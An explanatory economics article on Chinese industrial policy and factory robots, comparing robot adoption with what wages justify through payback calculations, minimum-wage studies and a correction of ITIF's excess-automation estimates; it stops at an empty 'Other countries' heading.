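# State Industrial Policy and Automation Beyond What Wages Justify

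## Robots, wages and industrial policy: the background

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces or how it produces it. For more than a decade, China has used it to put robots into factories. Ministries set targets for robot use, and some cities pay companies part of the price of the machines. This seems odd because Chinese industry grew by employing hundreds of millions of workers at low wages, and a firm that can hire cheaply has little reason to buy a machine.

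How odd China's level of robot use is depends on how many robots Chinese firms would buy at current labor costs without state support. Nobody directly observes this number, which is the country's wage-justified automation. State support is the most likely explanation for any robots beyond it.

### What a robot does, and when it pays

The International Federation of Robotics' *Industrial Robots* uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. In a factory this usually means a jointed arm that welds car bodies, feeds parts into a press, assembles electronics or stacks boxes. The definition excludes conveyor belts and machines that can only repeat one fixed motion. The federation, which is the robot industry's trade body, compiles the standard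 international counts of robots, and its members gain from a growing market.

*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the conditions that suit robots best as repetitive tasks, a predictable setting, large volumes, a need for precision and a buyer who can afford heavy spending up front. Car and electronics plants meet all of these conditions. Delicate handwork mostly does not, and *Rise of the Robots in China*, a research summary from Stanford SCCEI, reports that robots could not yet do such tasks cost-effectively.

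Cheap labor delays automation because a firm pays for a robot at the start and for a worker every month. Suppose a robot arm does 4,000 hours of human work a year, about two full-time jobs. It saves $12,000 a year where labor costs $3 an hour and $120,000 where labor costs $30 an hour. The payback period, the time it takes for labor savings to cover the purchase price, is ten times longer at the lower wage, and an owner who needs the money back sooner will hire people.

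Firms also buy robots to make better parts, reduce scrap, shorten cycle times and make work safer, according to the federation. Firms in poor countries can have all of these reasons too, so a robot in a low-wage plant is not by itself evidence of government pressure.

Analysts compare countries of different sizes by robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. For 2024, the International Federation of Robotics put South Korea first with 1,220, the United States at 307, the world average at 132 and Mexico at 62. China ranked 22nd with 166, based on updated labor data.

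### How many robots China uses

China's rank by robot density is modest because its workforce is so large, but it has far more robots than any other country. The federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counted 2,027,000 robots at work in Chinese factories in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier. Chinese firms installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. American factories had 393,700 robots in all, according to the federation's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

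The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reported that installations in China rose 20% in 2025 to 354,000, or 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. The release gave no new total for the Chinese stock, but adding the year's installations to the 2024 stock gives an upper limit of about 2.38 million, which does not subtract robots scrapped during the year.

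The rise is recent. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Rise of Robots in China*, traced the early years with the federation's sales data, and the later releases extend the series:

| Year | Robots installed in China | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 400 | 0.4% |
| 2005 | 4,500 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 15,000 | 12.4% |
| 2015 | 68,600 | 27.0% |
| 2016 | 87,000 | 29.6% |
| 2024 | 295,000 | 54% |
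| 2025 | 354,000 | 59% |

Three groups of industries took about seven in ten of the robots installed in 2025: electrical and electronics, cars, and metal and machinery. Chinese makers supplied 55% of all the robots installed that year.

Published robot counts differ in what they include. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports that the country produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than twice the number that the federation recorded as installed there from all suppliers. Exports account for some of the gap, and the bureau probably also counts simpler machines. Grant-Chapman and colleagues add that Chinese firms have a reason to overstate their robot purchases, because subsidies are tied to them.

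### Whether China still has abundant labor

A labor-abundant economy has many workers relative to its capital, and therefore low wages. China fit that description in 2005. Whether it still does depends on the measure used: the number of workers, their wages, or the number who cannot find work.

China's working-age population, usually defined internationally as ages 15 to 64, peaked at 997 million in 2014 and had fallen to 986 million by 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's shrinking working-age population send ripples through global economy*. Subtracting children and people aged 65 and over from the total in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) gives 968 million in November 2025, about 3% below the peak.

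Chinese officials use a narrower band, ages 16 to 59, in which the decline started earlier and has gone further. The World Economic Forum's *China's working-age population will fall 23% by 2050* (2016) puts the peak at 925 million in 2011. By the end of 2015 it was 911 million, after a record one-year fall of 4.9 million (World Economic Forum, *How will China's shrinking working-age population affect growth?*, 2016). At the end of 2025 it was 851 million, 8% below the peak.

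The country is also aging faster than some forecasts predicted. Zang's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* cites a projection of 21.7 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64 in 2026, but the bureau's survey implies 23 in late 2025. The Lowy Institute's *Working-age population* charts United Nations projections of 120 million fewer workers by 2040.

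China's working-age population can shrink without reducing the number of factory workers, because factories recruit from the countryside. Cheng and colleagues found that manufacturing employment grew from 62 million in 2005 to 103 million in 2016, while the working-age population grew more slowly and then began to shrink. The supply of rural workers has not run out. About 250 million people still worked outside urban areas in 2025, and there were 301 million migrant workers, slightly more than the year before. Many migrant workers hold no urban *hukou*, the household registration that ties public services to a home district. Only 48% of the population had one in 2023, according to BOFIT's *China's population continues to decline; birth rate remains low* (2025), while about two-thirds lived in cities.

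Factory employment in China has stopped growing. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) reported 114.3 million people working in industrial companies at the end of 2023, 0.8% fewer than in 2018. Roughly 105 million of them worked in manufacturing, and the rest in mines and utilities. By comparison, Vietnam's entire population is 102.3 million (Kim Anh, *Viet Nam's working age population accounts for almost 63%*, 2026).

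Wages in China have changed much more than the number of workers. Cheng and colleagues report that real manufacturing wages rose 9.7% a year between 2005 and 2016, nearly tripling. They also cite an estimate that Chinese manufacturing labor cost $3.30 an hour in 2015. That was more than in Vietnam, India, Indonesia, Thailand or Malaysia, but less than half the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. On some estimates, Chinese factory wages passed Mexico's at around the same time.

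Comparable hourly estimates for recent years are harder to find, but output per worker sets a rough upper limit on labor costs, since an economy cannot for long pay its workers more than they produce. The National Bureau of Statistics of China put output per worker at 184,413 yuan in 2025, about $25,800 at that year's exchange rate. At 2,000 hours a year, the average hour of Chinese labor must cost less than $13, and probably a good deal less, because part of output goes to the owners of capital. The limit for factory workers is somewhat higher because they produce more than the average worker.

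Despite talk of labor shortages, many young people are unemployed. The overall urban unemployment rate averaged only 5.2% in 2025. The official rate for urban residents aged 16 to 24 is much higher and reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, after which the statistics bureau suspended the series and later resumed it with a method that excludes students. High youth unemployment can coexist with unfilled factory jobs. Universities expanded enrollment by about 18% a year between 1999 and 2009, and Cheng and colleagues note that manufacturers have trouble attracting college-educated workers.

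By these figures, Chinese labor is expensive next to Vietnam's or India's and cheap next to that of the United States. The term "labor-abundant" described China much better in 2005 than in 2025, so any argument that its robots are excessive has to compare them with wages from the same year.

### How Chinese policy is layered

The Chinese state has several levels of government with different jobs. At the top, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set direction through five-year plans. The fifteenth runs from 2026 to 2030. Its outline is the main framework document for the rest of government, as the federation's *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy* explains, and it places robotics at the center of industrial modernization. The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, reports on progress once a year. In March 2026,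 it presented its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) to the national legislature on the State Council's behalf.

Ministries turn policy direction into guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its first guidance on the robot industry in 2013. In 2016, it published a five-year plan for robotics alone with the planning commission and the finance ministry. Such documents set numerical goals, including for robot density, but account for relatively little of the funding.

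Most of the money comes from local governments. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe a central government that coordinates and provides some seed funding, while provinces and cities finance much of the rest. In 2014, for example, Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots. This is a demand-side robot subsidy, meaning public money for the firm that buys or uses a robot. Support therefore varies from place to place, which Cheng and colleagues relate to differences in local budgets, industry and leaders' priorities. As a result, two factories with the same wages can face different prices for the same robot, and researchers can use that difference to study the effects of subsidies.

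State-owned enterprises (SOEs), companies that a government owns or controls, give the state a more direct route because it can instruct them as their owner, rather than having to make a purchase attractive as it does with private firms. Grant-Chapman and colleagues point to China Mobile, a state-affiliated telecommunications company that bought $17 million worth of humanoid robots from Chinese makers in 2025 and holds a stake in one of them, Unitree. State-controlled firms are a large part of Chinese industry, earning 28% of the profits of the country's larger industrial companies in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China.

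### Two explanations

One explanation for why Chinese firms bought robots is commercial. Wages rose, workers became harder to find, and robots became cheaper and more capable, so buying them was profitable. Cheng and colleagues compare this to 18th-century Britain, where high labor costs accompanied the Industrial Revolution. The other explanation is political. Firms bought robots because of government plans, subsidies and pressure from state owners.

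Observers tend to attribute China's robot adoption to both state policy and market forces. In *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a story by the state news agency Xinhua, Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics, credits the national robotics strategy of ten years ago. In the same story, the federation expects labor shortages to keep demand growing. Grant-Chapman and colleagues call policy crucial but think commercial forces are "arguably even more important", above all the size of Chinese manufacturing.

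The timing of robot adoption does not settle whether commercial motives or state policy drove it. Robot use began to climb around 2003, when growth of the working-age population peaked, and sped up after 2010, before the ministry issued its first guidance. That favors the commercial account. But the steepest early growth came after 2013, when the working-age population was about to shrink and the policy drive was beginning, so both accounts fit those years.

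The mix of industries is a little more informative. Cheng and colleagues found that robots in China went mainly to car and electronics plants, much as they did in Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United States. One would expect this if engineering and cost decided where robots go, though a subsidy could still raise the total without changing the mix. In food and beverage, a newer market for robots, installations rose 86% in 2024 and then fell 37% in 2025, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Labor costs do not swing that much from year to year, so wages cannot explain the change, but either a short-lived subsidy or a wave of new plants could.

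The two accounts lead to different predictions where wages and policy give firms different incentives to automate. If firms buy robots because the robots are profitable, purchases should be highest where labor costs most and should continue after a city ends its subsidy. If the state drives purchases, they should be higher where local budgets are larger and state ownership is more common, and they should cluster around the deadlines for official targets. Both explanations can apply to a single factory, when a subsidy leads it to make a purchase that was already close to profitable.

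## The level of automation that wages justify

A firm that automates for purely commercial reasons installs a machine only when it costs less than hiring people to do the same work. In The Straits Times' *Every day, we think about how to upgrade* (2025), Sun Zhongwei, who studies industrial relations at South China Normal University, describes this as calculating "whether the cost of the machinery justifies the wages saved." Sun expects this calculation to stop Chinese automation from going so far that it undermines factory employment. That expectation is safe only if firms pay the full cost of their machines, and some Chinese cities pay part of it.

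### The decision for a single task

A robot usually takes over a particular task, so economists model the decision one task at a time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, define the saving from a robot as:

cost saving = 1 − (cost of the work by robot ÷ cost of the same work by hand)

Firms adopt no robots when the saving is negative. Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, reported Boston Consulting Group figures that fit this formula. In the American car industry, a spot-welding machine cost $8 an hour and a worker $25, a saving of 68%. The consultants also found that companies consider replacing workers only when the machine is at least 15% cheaper, presumably because changing a production line is risky and disruptive.

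Chinese factory labor cost $3.30 an hour that year, so the machine, at $8 an hour, would have cost more than twice as much as the worker it replaced. To save on wages, a Chinese plant needed either a much cheaper machine or one that did the work of several people.

Subsidies and borrowing costs also affect what a firm pays. Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, builds both into a model of Chinese industry, in which a firm automates a task when:

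(1 − *s*) × *r* + *b* < *w* ÷ *g*

Here *r* is the annual rent for one unit of robot capacity, *s* is the share of that rent the government pays, and *b* is the extra cost to the firm of poor access to credit. On the other side, *w* is a worker's annual wage and *g* is the number of units of robot capacity needed to match one worker at the task. The value of *g* is lower for tasks that robots do better relative to people. The firm automates the tasks with the lowest *g* and stops at the task where the two sides are equal.

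Suppose a unit of robot capacity rents for $5,000 and a firm has no trouble borrowing. At a wage of $60,000, it automates every task in which a worker does the work of fewer than 12 units of robot capacity. At $15,000, the cutoff is 3, and a 20% subsidy raises it by 25%, to 3.75. Now suppose another firm paying $15,000 has such poor credit that *b* is also $5,000. Its cutoff is 1.5, and the subsidy raises it by only 11%, to 1.67, because the subsidy reduces *r* but not *b*. Ma concludes that a uniform subsidy helps firms with easy access to credit the most.

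That conclusion depends on adding the borrowing cost to the subsidized rent. Su (2025), in *Discussion of “How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?”*, asks whether the model should multiply the two instead. If it did, the subsidy would raise both firms' cutoffs by 25%. Multiplying seems right for a firm that pays a high interest rate, since a subsidy reduces the loan as well as the price. Adding, as Ma does, better describes a firm that banks refuse to lend more to, whatever the robot costs.

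### The payback period

Factory managers mostly use a simpler calculation, the payback period. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, used it to compare countries in ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* The think tank assumed a $250,000 system that runs two shifts a day and replaces two operators on each shift. It also assumed that the firm keeps 10% of the labor to run the system. The system therefore saves 90% of four workers' pay, or 3.6 times the annual pay of one:

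payback period in years = $250,000 ÷ (3.6 × annual pay)

At $60,000 a worker, the system saves $216,000 a year and pays for itself in about 14 months. At $15,000, it saves $54,000 a year and takes 4.6 years. (ITIF gives 15 months for South Korea, where pay was $45,960, but this formula gives 18. The vendor's calculator that ITIF used probably counts other savings too.)

The table shows how the payback period, in years, changes with the assumptions:

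| Case | Pay of $60,000 | Pay of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two shifts, no subsidy | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 20% subsidy on the whole system | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Whole system at half price | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Robot arm at half price, other costs unchanged | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| One shift | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Three shifts | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Pay rising 10% a year | 1.1 | 4.0 |

Halving the price of the whole system shortens the payback period much more than a 20% subsidy. But Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them. On that estimate, halving only the arm's price cuts the cost of the system by a sixth. A 20% subsidy on the arm alone does even less, cutting the payback period at $15,000 from 4.6 years to 4.3. Much of what these specialists charge covers wages, so a system should also cost less to install in China than in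 the United States. ITIF used the same $250,000 everywhere, which probably understates how profitable robots are in low-wage countries.

The formula also gives the wage at which a robot becomes worth buying. A firm that wants its money back in three years buys the $250,000 system if it pays workers more than about $23,100. With a 20% subsidy, the threshold falls to about $18,500. The subsidy changes the decision only for firms that pay between those two amounts. Firms that pay more would have bought the robot anyway but still collect the subsidy.

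Payback periods ignore everything that happens after a machine has paid for itself. Thomas, Kneifel and Parekh (2024), in *A Guide to the Smart Investment Tools*, written for American manufacturers, recommend net present value. This is the sum of all future savings, each discounted at an interest rate because later money is worth less, minus the machine's cost. Suppose the machine lasts ten years and workers earn $15,000. A firm that can borrow at 8% gains about $112,000 by buying it, even though the payback period is 4.6 years. A firm that can borrow only at 20% loses about $24,000 on the same machine. Two firms that pay the same wages can therefore be right to make opposite choices.

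### What the wage leaves out

Robots have benefits besides saving wages. If the system also reduces scrap by $20,000 a year, the payback period falls from 1.2 years to 1.1 at $60,000 a worker, and from 4.6 years to 3.4 at $15,000. Quality, reliability and speed therefore matter more to the decision to automate where labor is cheap, so a calculation based only on wages is least reliable in the countries where robot use looks most excessive.

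The number of shifts matters as much as the wage, because a system that runs two shifts replaces twice as many workers as a system that runs one. At the appliance maker Midea's air-conditioner plant in Guangdong, which the Straits Times visited, more than 200 robots can work around the clock. Large plants also spread the cost of engineering over more output. Midea still leaves assembly to people because automating everything would cost too much, and the plant employs about 4,000 workers in peak season.

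High staff turnover makes workers cost more than their wages, since the firm has to keep recruiting and training replacements. In the Chinese firms that Cheng and colleagues surveyed, an average of 31% of the workforce quit each year, and firms where more workers quit were more likely to use robots. Dangerous work adds costs too, but a firm counts only the injuries it pays for through compensation, higher wages or lost production.

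Industry mix can make a whole country look over-automated or under-automated. ITIF notes that carmakers account for 30% to 60% of robot use, depending on the country. A country that makes cars will have more robots than one that makes clothes, even if their wages are the same. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks product demand, liability, regulation, workers' acceptance and the cost of reorganizing the workplace as equal in importance to relative cost in influencing automation.

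### Whether firms respond to wages

If firms decide this way, those whose labor suddenly becomes more expensive should automate more than similar firms whose labor does not. Minimum wage increases provide a test, because governments impose them on firms.

Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, used customs records to compare robot imports by manufacturers that had employed many minimum-wage workers in 2015 with imports by those that had employed few. They found no significant effect on robot imports overall. Only 716 of about 465,600 manufacturers had ever imported a robot, and most of the firms were too small to consider buying one.

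Larger Turkish firms did respond. For each additional percentage point of minimum-wage workers, a medium-sized firm became 0.4% more likely to import a robot. For firms with 250 or more workers, the paper's abstract gives 2.7% and its text gives 2%. This difference by size fits the payback calculation, since a firm with few workers per shift cannot keep a $250,000 system busy. The response was also stronger where more of the minimum-wage workers did routine or blue-collar jobs. But minimum-wage workers made up only 4.8% of the workforce at firms that imported robots, so the minimum wage is a weak measure of labor costs at those firms.

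The evidence from China is clearer. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, by Fan, Hu and Tang, compares neighboring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders, where the economies are similar but the minimum wages differ. Between 2004 and 2007, the minimum wage had a negligible effect on robot imports. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% higher minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, an increase of more than half over the average probability of 0.19%. The effect was stronger for private firms, as one would expect if firms were responding to labor costs.

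The change between the two periods is also consistent with a wage threshold above which robots are profitable. When wages are far below it, a 10% increase doesn't lead any firm to buy robots. As wages rise and robots get cheaper, more firms come close to the threshold, and the same 10% increase leads more of them to buy.

*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found, using import data for 2001 to 2012, that rising minimum wages affected robot adoption. An earlier version of the study, Freeman (2020), estimated that one robot replaced about 15 workers in China. If that is right, ITIF's assumption of four workers is far too low, and a $250,000 system would repay its cost in just over a year even at $15,000 a worker. But the estimate comes from comparing firms' output, so it may include the benefits of other changes that firms made at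 the same time.

In a similar study of the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and four co-authors used census records for 1992 to 2021 to compare firms on either side of state borders. Their paper, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), reports that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. The data covered roughly 240,000 firms, according to Lichtenberg's *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (2026). Lichtenberg also cites German research on the national minimum wage introduced in 2015, which found that plants with many routine manual workers were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

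These results all show that higher labor costs lead some firms to buy robots, but not how many of China's two million robots were bought because of wages. The American, Turkish and Chinese studies also detect robots through imports. That worked well for China before 2012 but would miss much of its more recent buying, because Chinese makers now supply more than half the market.

### Induced innovation

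Wages may also affect which machines are invented. The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea now called induced innovation. The historian Robert Allen used it to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Labor there was expensive and coal was cheap, so a machine such as the spinning jenny could repay its cost in Britain but hardly in France.

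Both arguments have critics. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to reduce total costs, and that a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on labor, so expensive labor gives inventors no special reason to save labor. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that the British women and children who spun by hand earned very little, which is evidence against the claim that their high wages made spinning machines worth inventing. Other historians accept that British wages were high but argue that British workers were also more productive, so their labor was not expensive for what it produced.

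The modern evidence concerns aging more than wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found in *Demographics and Automation* that aging countries adopt more robots and develop more automation technology because they run short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production work. Robots in these countries fill jobs for which there are not enough people. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that this may be why robots have hurt workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

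Japanese and German firms paid to develop robots because their own labor was expensive, and factories in countries such as China could then buy them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* summarizes work by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who found that falling robot prices increased robot use. The level of automation that wages justify in China can therefore rise even in a year when Chinese wages do not.

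### Three meanings of "beyond what wages justify"

A robot can be excessive in three senses. The pay it saves at current wages may not repay its price quickly enough. The firm may be unwilling to buy it without state support, even after counting turnover, quality, interest and everything else that affects its profits. Or its total costs to society may exceed its total benefits. The second sense matches wage-justified automation. People often switch between the three in the middle of an argument.

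A firm may buy a robot early because it expects wages to rise. For example, a firm might pay workers $15,000 a year, be able to borrow only at 20%, and expect a $250,000 system to last ten years. At constant wages, it would lose about $24,000 on the system, so current wages don't justify the purchase. If it expects pay to rise 10% a year, close to the actual rate in Chinese manufacturing between 2005 and 2016, it expects to gain about $64,000 and has reason to buy without government encouragement. The firm may still be wrong to buy now, since it might get a cheaper and better robot by waiting. BCG warned in its research on robotics that investing too early can be as costly as investing too late. But buying too early for this reason is an ordinary business mistake and not evidence of industrial policy.

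Suppose the same firm expects constant wages, and its city pays 20% of the price. The subsidy turns the $24,000 loss into a gain of about $26,000, so the firm buys a robot that its private costs don't justify. Whether the robot is bad for society depends on why the firm pays 20% interest. If banks favor large or state-connected companies and neglect a sound small firm, the true cost of capital may be closer to 8%, and at that rate the system is worth buying without a subsidy. In Ma's model, poor access to credit keeps automation below the social optimum, and a subsidy can move it closer. If the firm pays 20% because it is likely to go bankrupt, the interest rate is about right and the subsidy pays for a bad investment.

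A robot can also be profitable for its owner but bad for society. If a plant replaces older migrant workers who cannot find other jobs, it saves their full wages, but society saves much less because the workers now produce little or nothing. Sun expects many such workers to return to their rural homes and do odd jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, after allowing for the benefits of cheaper goods. Conversely, if injured workers bear most of the cost of their injuries, a robot that takes over hazardous work may be good for society even when the firm has no reason to buy it.

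Data on pay and robot counts are available for many countries, so it is fairly easy to estimate how many robots a country has beyond what current wages justify. Estimating how many it has beyond what firms' private costs justify is harder, because it requires knowing what each firm would have done without support, and support can be hard to see. A state bank that lends to a factory at below-market rates subsidizes its robots just as a city does by paying part of their price, but the loan will not appear in any list of robot subsidies.

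## Measuring how far countries exceed that level

The best-known estimates of robot use beyond what wages predict come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In 2018, it reported that China had 153% more robots in 2017 than its wages predicted. Its *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* put the excess at 8 times for 2021, and its 2024 report *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* put it at 12.5 times for 2022.

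Most of that increase comes from faulty data. In the corrected data, China had about twice as many robots in 2021 as the same method predicts from its wages, and even that figure depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

### How ITIF calculates the gap

The method starts from the world's average robot density, which was 85 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017, and adjusts it for how quickly a robot pays for itself in each country:

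expected density = world average density ÷ relative payback period

A country's relative payback period is its payback period divided by the average for the 27 countries in the study. South Korea's payback period of 15 months was 0.41 times the average, so its expected density was 85 ÷ 0.41 = 207 robots per 10,000 workers. It actually had 710, or 3.4 times as many. ITIF calls this "2.4 times more", which MIT Technology Review misread as 2.4 times the expected number.

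The $250,000 that ITIF assumed for a robot system has almost no effect on the result, because halving the price everywhere would halve every payback period, including the average, and leave the relative periods unchanged. The price matters only if it differs between countries. In effect, expected density is proportional to pay, with each $1,000 of annual pay adding about 4.5 robots per 10,000 workers.

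The table shows the results of applying the formula to other countries in the study. Expected densities and payback periods for countries other than South Korea are calculated backwards from the published gaps. China's density of 97 is the International Federation of Robotics' figure at the time.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2017 | Expected | Actual ÷ expected | Payback period, years |
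|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 710 | 207 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Singapore | 658 | 244 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Thailand | 48 | 19 | 2.6 | 14 |
| China | 97 | 38 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Germany | 322 | 393 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| United States | 200 | 392 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| India | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 29 |

The last column shows that expected density differs from wage-justified automation. In India, a robot would take 29 years to pay for itself and would probably wear out first, so a firm that only wanted to save wages would buy none. The formula still gives India an expected density of nine robots per 10,000 workers. The minimum wage studies suggest that firms have a cutoff for buying robots, and nothing in a firm's decision implies that robot use should rise in exact proportion to pay.

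The size of the gap also depends on which countries are in the sample. India's payback period is so long that it accounts for about a third of the total for all 27 countries. Without India, the average payback period would fall from about 37 months to 25, and every country's ratio would rise by half. China's would rise from 2.5 to 3.8 even if nothing in China changed. Comparisons between two countries avoid this problem because the average cancels out.

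### An out-of-date baseline

For its 2021 figures, ITIF seems to have updated only each country's robot density. American density rose 37% between 2017 and 2021, from 200 to 274, and the ratio of actual to expected robots also rose 37%, from 0.51 to 0.70. South Korea's density and ratio both rose 41%. The ratios would have grown much less if ITIF had also updated the world average, which the federation put at 141 for 2021.

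The same scaling explains China's figure. China's robot density rose from 97 to 322, which raises the ratio from 2.53 to 8.4. Dividing 8.4 by the American 0.70 gives the "12 times" in the report's title. ITIF was therefore comparing Chinese robots in 2021 with the world's robots and wages of about 2017. Scaling to the 2022 density of 392 gives only about 10, so the 12.5 for that year must involve some further change.

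### The missing workers

The Chinese densities were wrong. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* explains that the federation divides its robot counts by employment figures from several sources, including the OECD, the International Labour Organization and national statistics offices. The federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers, ahead of Germany with 429 and the United States with 295.

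Amelia Michael, writing as ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, worked out how many workers that figure implied:

1,760,000 robots ÷ 470 × 10,000 = about 37 million workers

The same calculation for the United States gives 12.9 million, which matches official employment data. But China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Michael traced the smaller number to a category in the Chinese statistical yearbook called "urban non-private units", which had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. The category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies, which now employ most Chinese factory workers. Dividing by 105 million workers instead gave a density of 167.

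The International Federation of Robotics' yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), put China at 567 and the world at 177 for 2024. In April 2026, the federation cut these figures to the current 166 and 132, citing updated data from China's statistics bureau. China fell from third place to 22nd, well behind the United States.

The federation's new figure of 166 almost equals Michael's 167, but partly by coincidence. Michael's figure is for 2023 and counts only employees. The federation's is for 2024, when China had 2,027,000 robots, so it implies about 122 million workers, very close to the census total with the self-employed included. By the federation's new method, density in 2023 was about 142. Many self-employed manufacturers probably run workshops too small to use a robot, so including them makes China look less automated than its factories are.

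In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026), Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction and thought people would have to "rethink how we see China as a robot power". Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, expected China to climb the ranking quickly at its current pace. China has started to climb, and is 19th in the federation's 2025 figures, with a density of 193 against 152 for the world, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish trade report from November 2026. The correction greatly lowers the measured level of Chinese robot use, but growth is still very fast, with density up 147% between 2020 and 2025.

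### Recalculating the 2021 estimate

Correcting the estimate for 2021 takes four steps:

1. China's density. The correction for 2024 cut it from 567 to 166, or to 29% of the old figure. The same cut takes the 2021 density from 322 to 94.
2. The world average. The correction for 2024 cut it from 177 to 132, or to 75%, because China has so many of the world's factory workers. That takes the 2021 average from 141 to 105.
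3. The expected density. China's relative payback period in ITIF's data was 2.2, so its expected density is 105 ÷ 2.2, or about 47.
4. The ratio. 94 ÷ 47 = 2.0.

| Calculation for 2021 | China's density | World average | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF's estimate | 322 | 85 | 8.4 |
| With the world average for 2021 | 322 | 141 | 5.1 |
| With all Chinese workers counted as well | 94 | 105 | 2.0 |

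China's excess falls from 740% to about 100%. Applying the 2024 correction to 2021 assumes that the old method missed a similar share of workers in both years. The 2023 figures support this assumption, since that year's density was revised from 470 to about 142, or 30% of the old figure.

The ratio to the United States falls less, from 12 to 3.5, because only the Chinese workforce affects it. But ITIF's figures imply that an American factory worker costs ten times as much as a Chinese one, while the hourly costs cited earlier for 2015 ($25 in the American car industry and $3.30 in Chinese manufacturing) differ by less than eight times. With that smaller wage gap, Chinese firms used about 2.6 times as many robots as American firms relative to wages.

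Other assumptions can move China's own ratio a long way in either direction:

| Change to the corrected estimate for 2021 | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Count 105 million employees and no self-employed people | 2.2 |
| Leave India out of the average payback period | 3.0 |
| Expect density to rise with the square of pay | 4.4 |
| Raise Chinese pay by 25% relative to other countries | 1.6 |
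| Make robot systems 30% cheaper in China | 1.4 |
| Make both changes, to pay and to price | 1.1 |

The changes to pay and price are the most realistic of these. ITIF's figures imply annual pay of about $8,500, which was probably too low by 2021 because Chinese wages were rising quickly. ITIF also quotes an estimate that Chinese robots cost 30% less than European and Japanese ones, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite research putting the materials for a robot arm at less than half what they cost in the United States. A 30% discount on every system is still generous for 2021, because foreign makers supplied most of China's robots then and the arm is only part of a system's cost.

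Robot use may rise faster than pay, for example with the square of pay. This should happen if robots are mostly unprofitable for firms in low-wage countries and mostly profitable for firms in high-wage countries. Expected robot use in China would then be lower, and the excess larger. In the opposite case, robots spread to all large car and electronics plants regardless of local wages. ITIF's rule, that robot use rises in strict proportion to pay, lies between the two.

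Chinese robot use has grown faster than the world's since 2021. If relative wages have not changed since 2017, the 2025 densities put Chinese robot use at 2.8 times the level the method predicts. If Chinese pay has instead risen by half relative to other countries, the ratio is 1.9. Either way, China's robot use is probably above the predicted level, but far less than 8 or 12 times that level.

ITIF does not appear to have revised its estimates or commented on the federation's correction. Its report on American robot policy (Atkinson, Ostertag and Long, 2025), published nine months before the correction, called American adoption "anemic" and behind China's. On the new densities, American factories have more robots per worker than Chinese ones, and China leads only after an adjustment for wages.

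### Other countries

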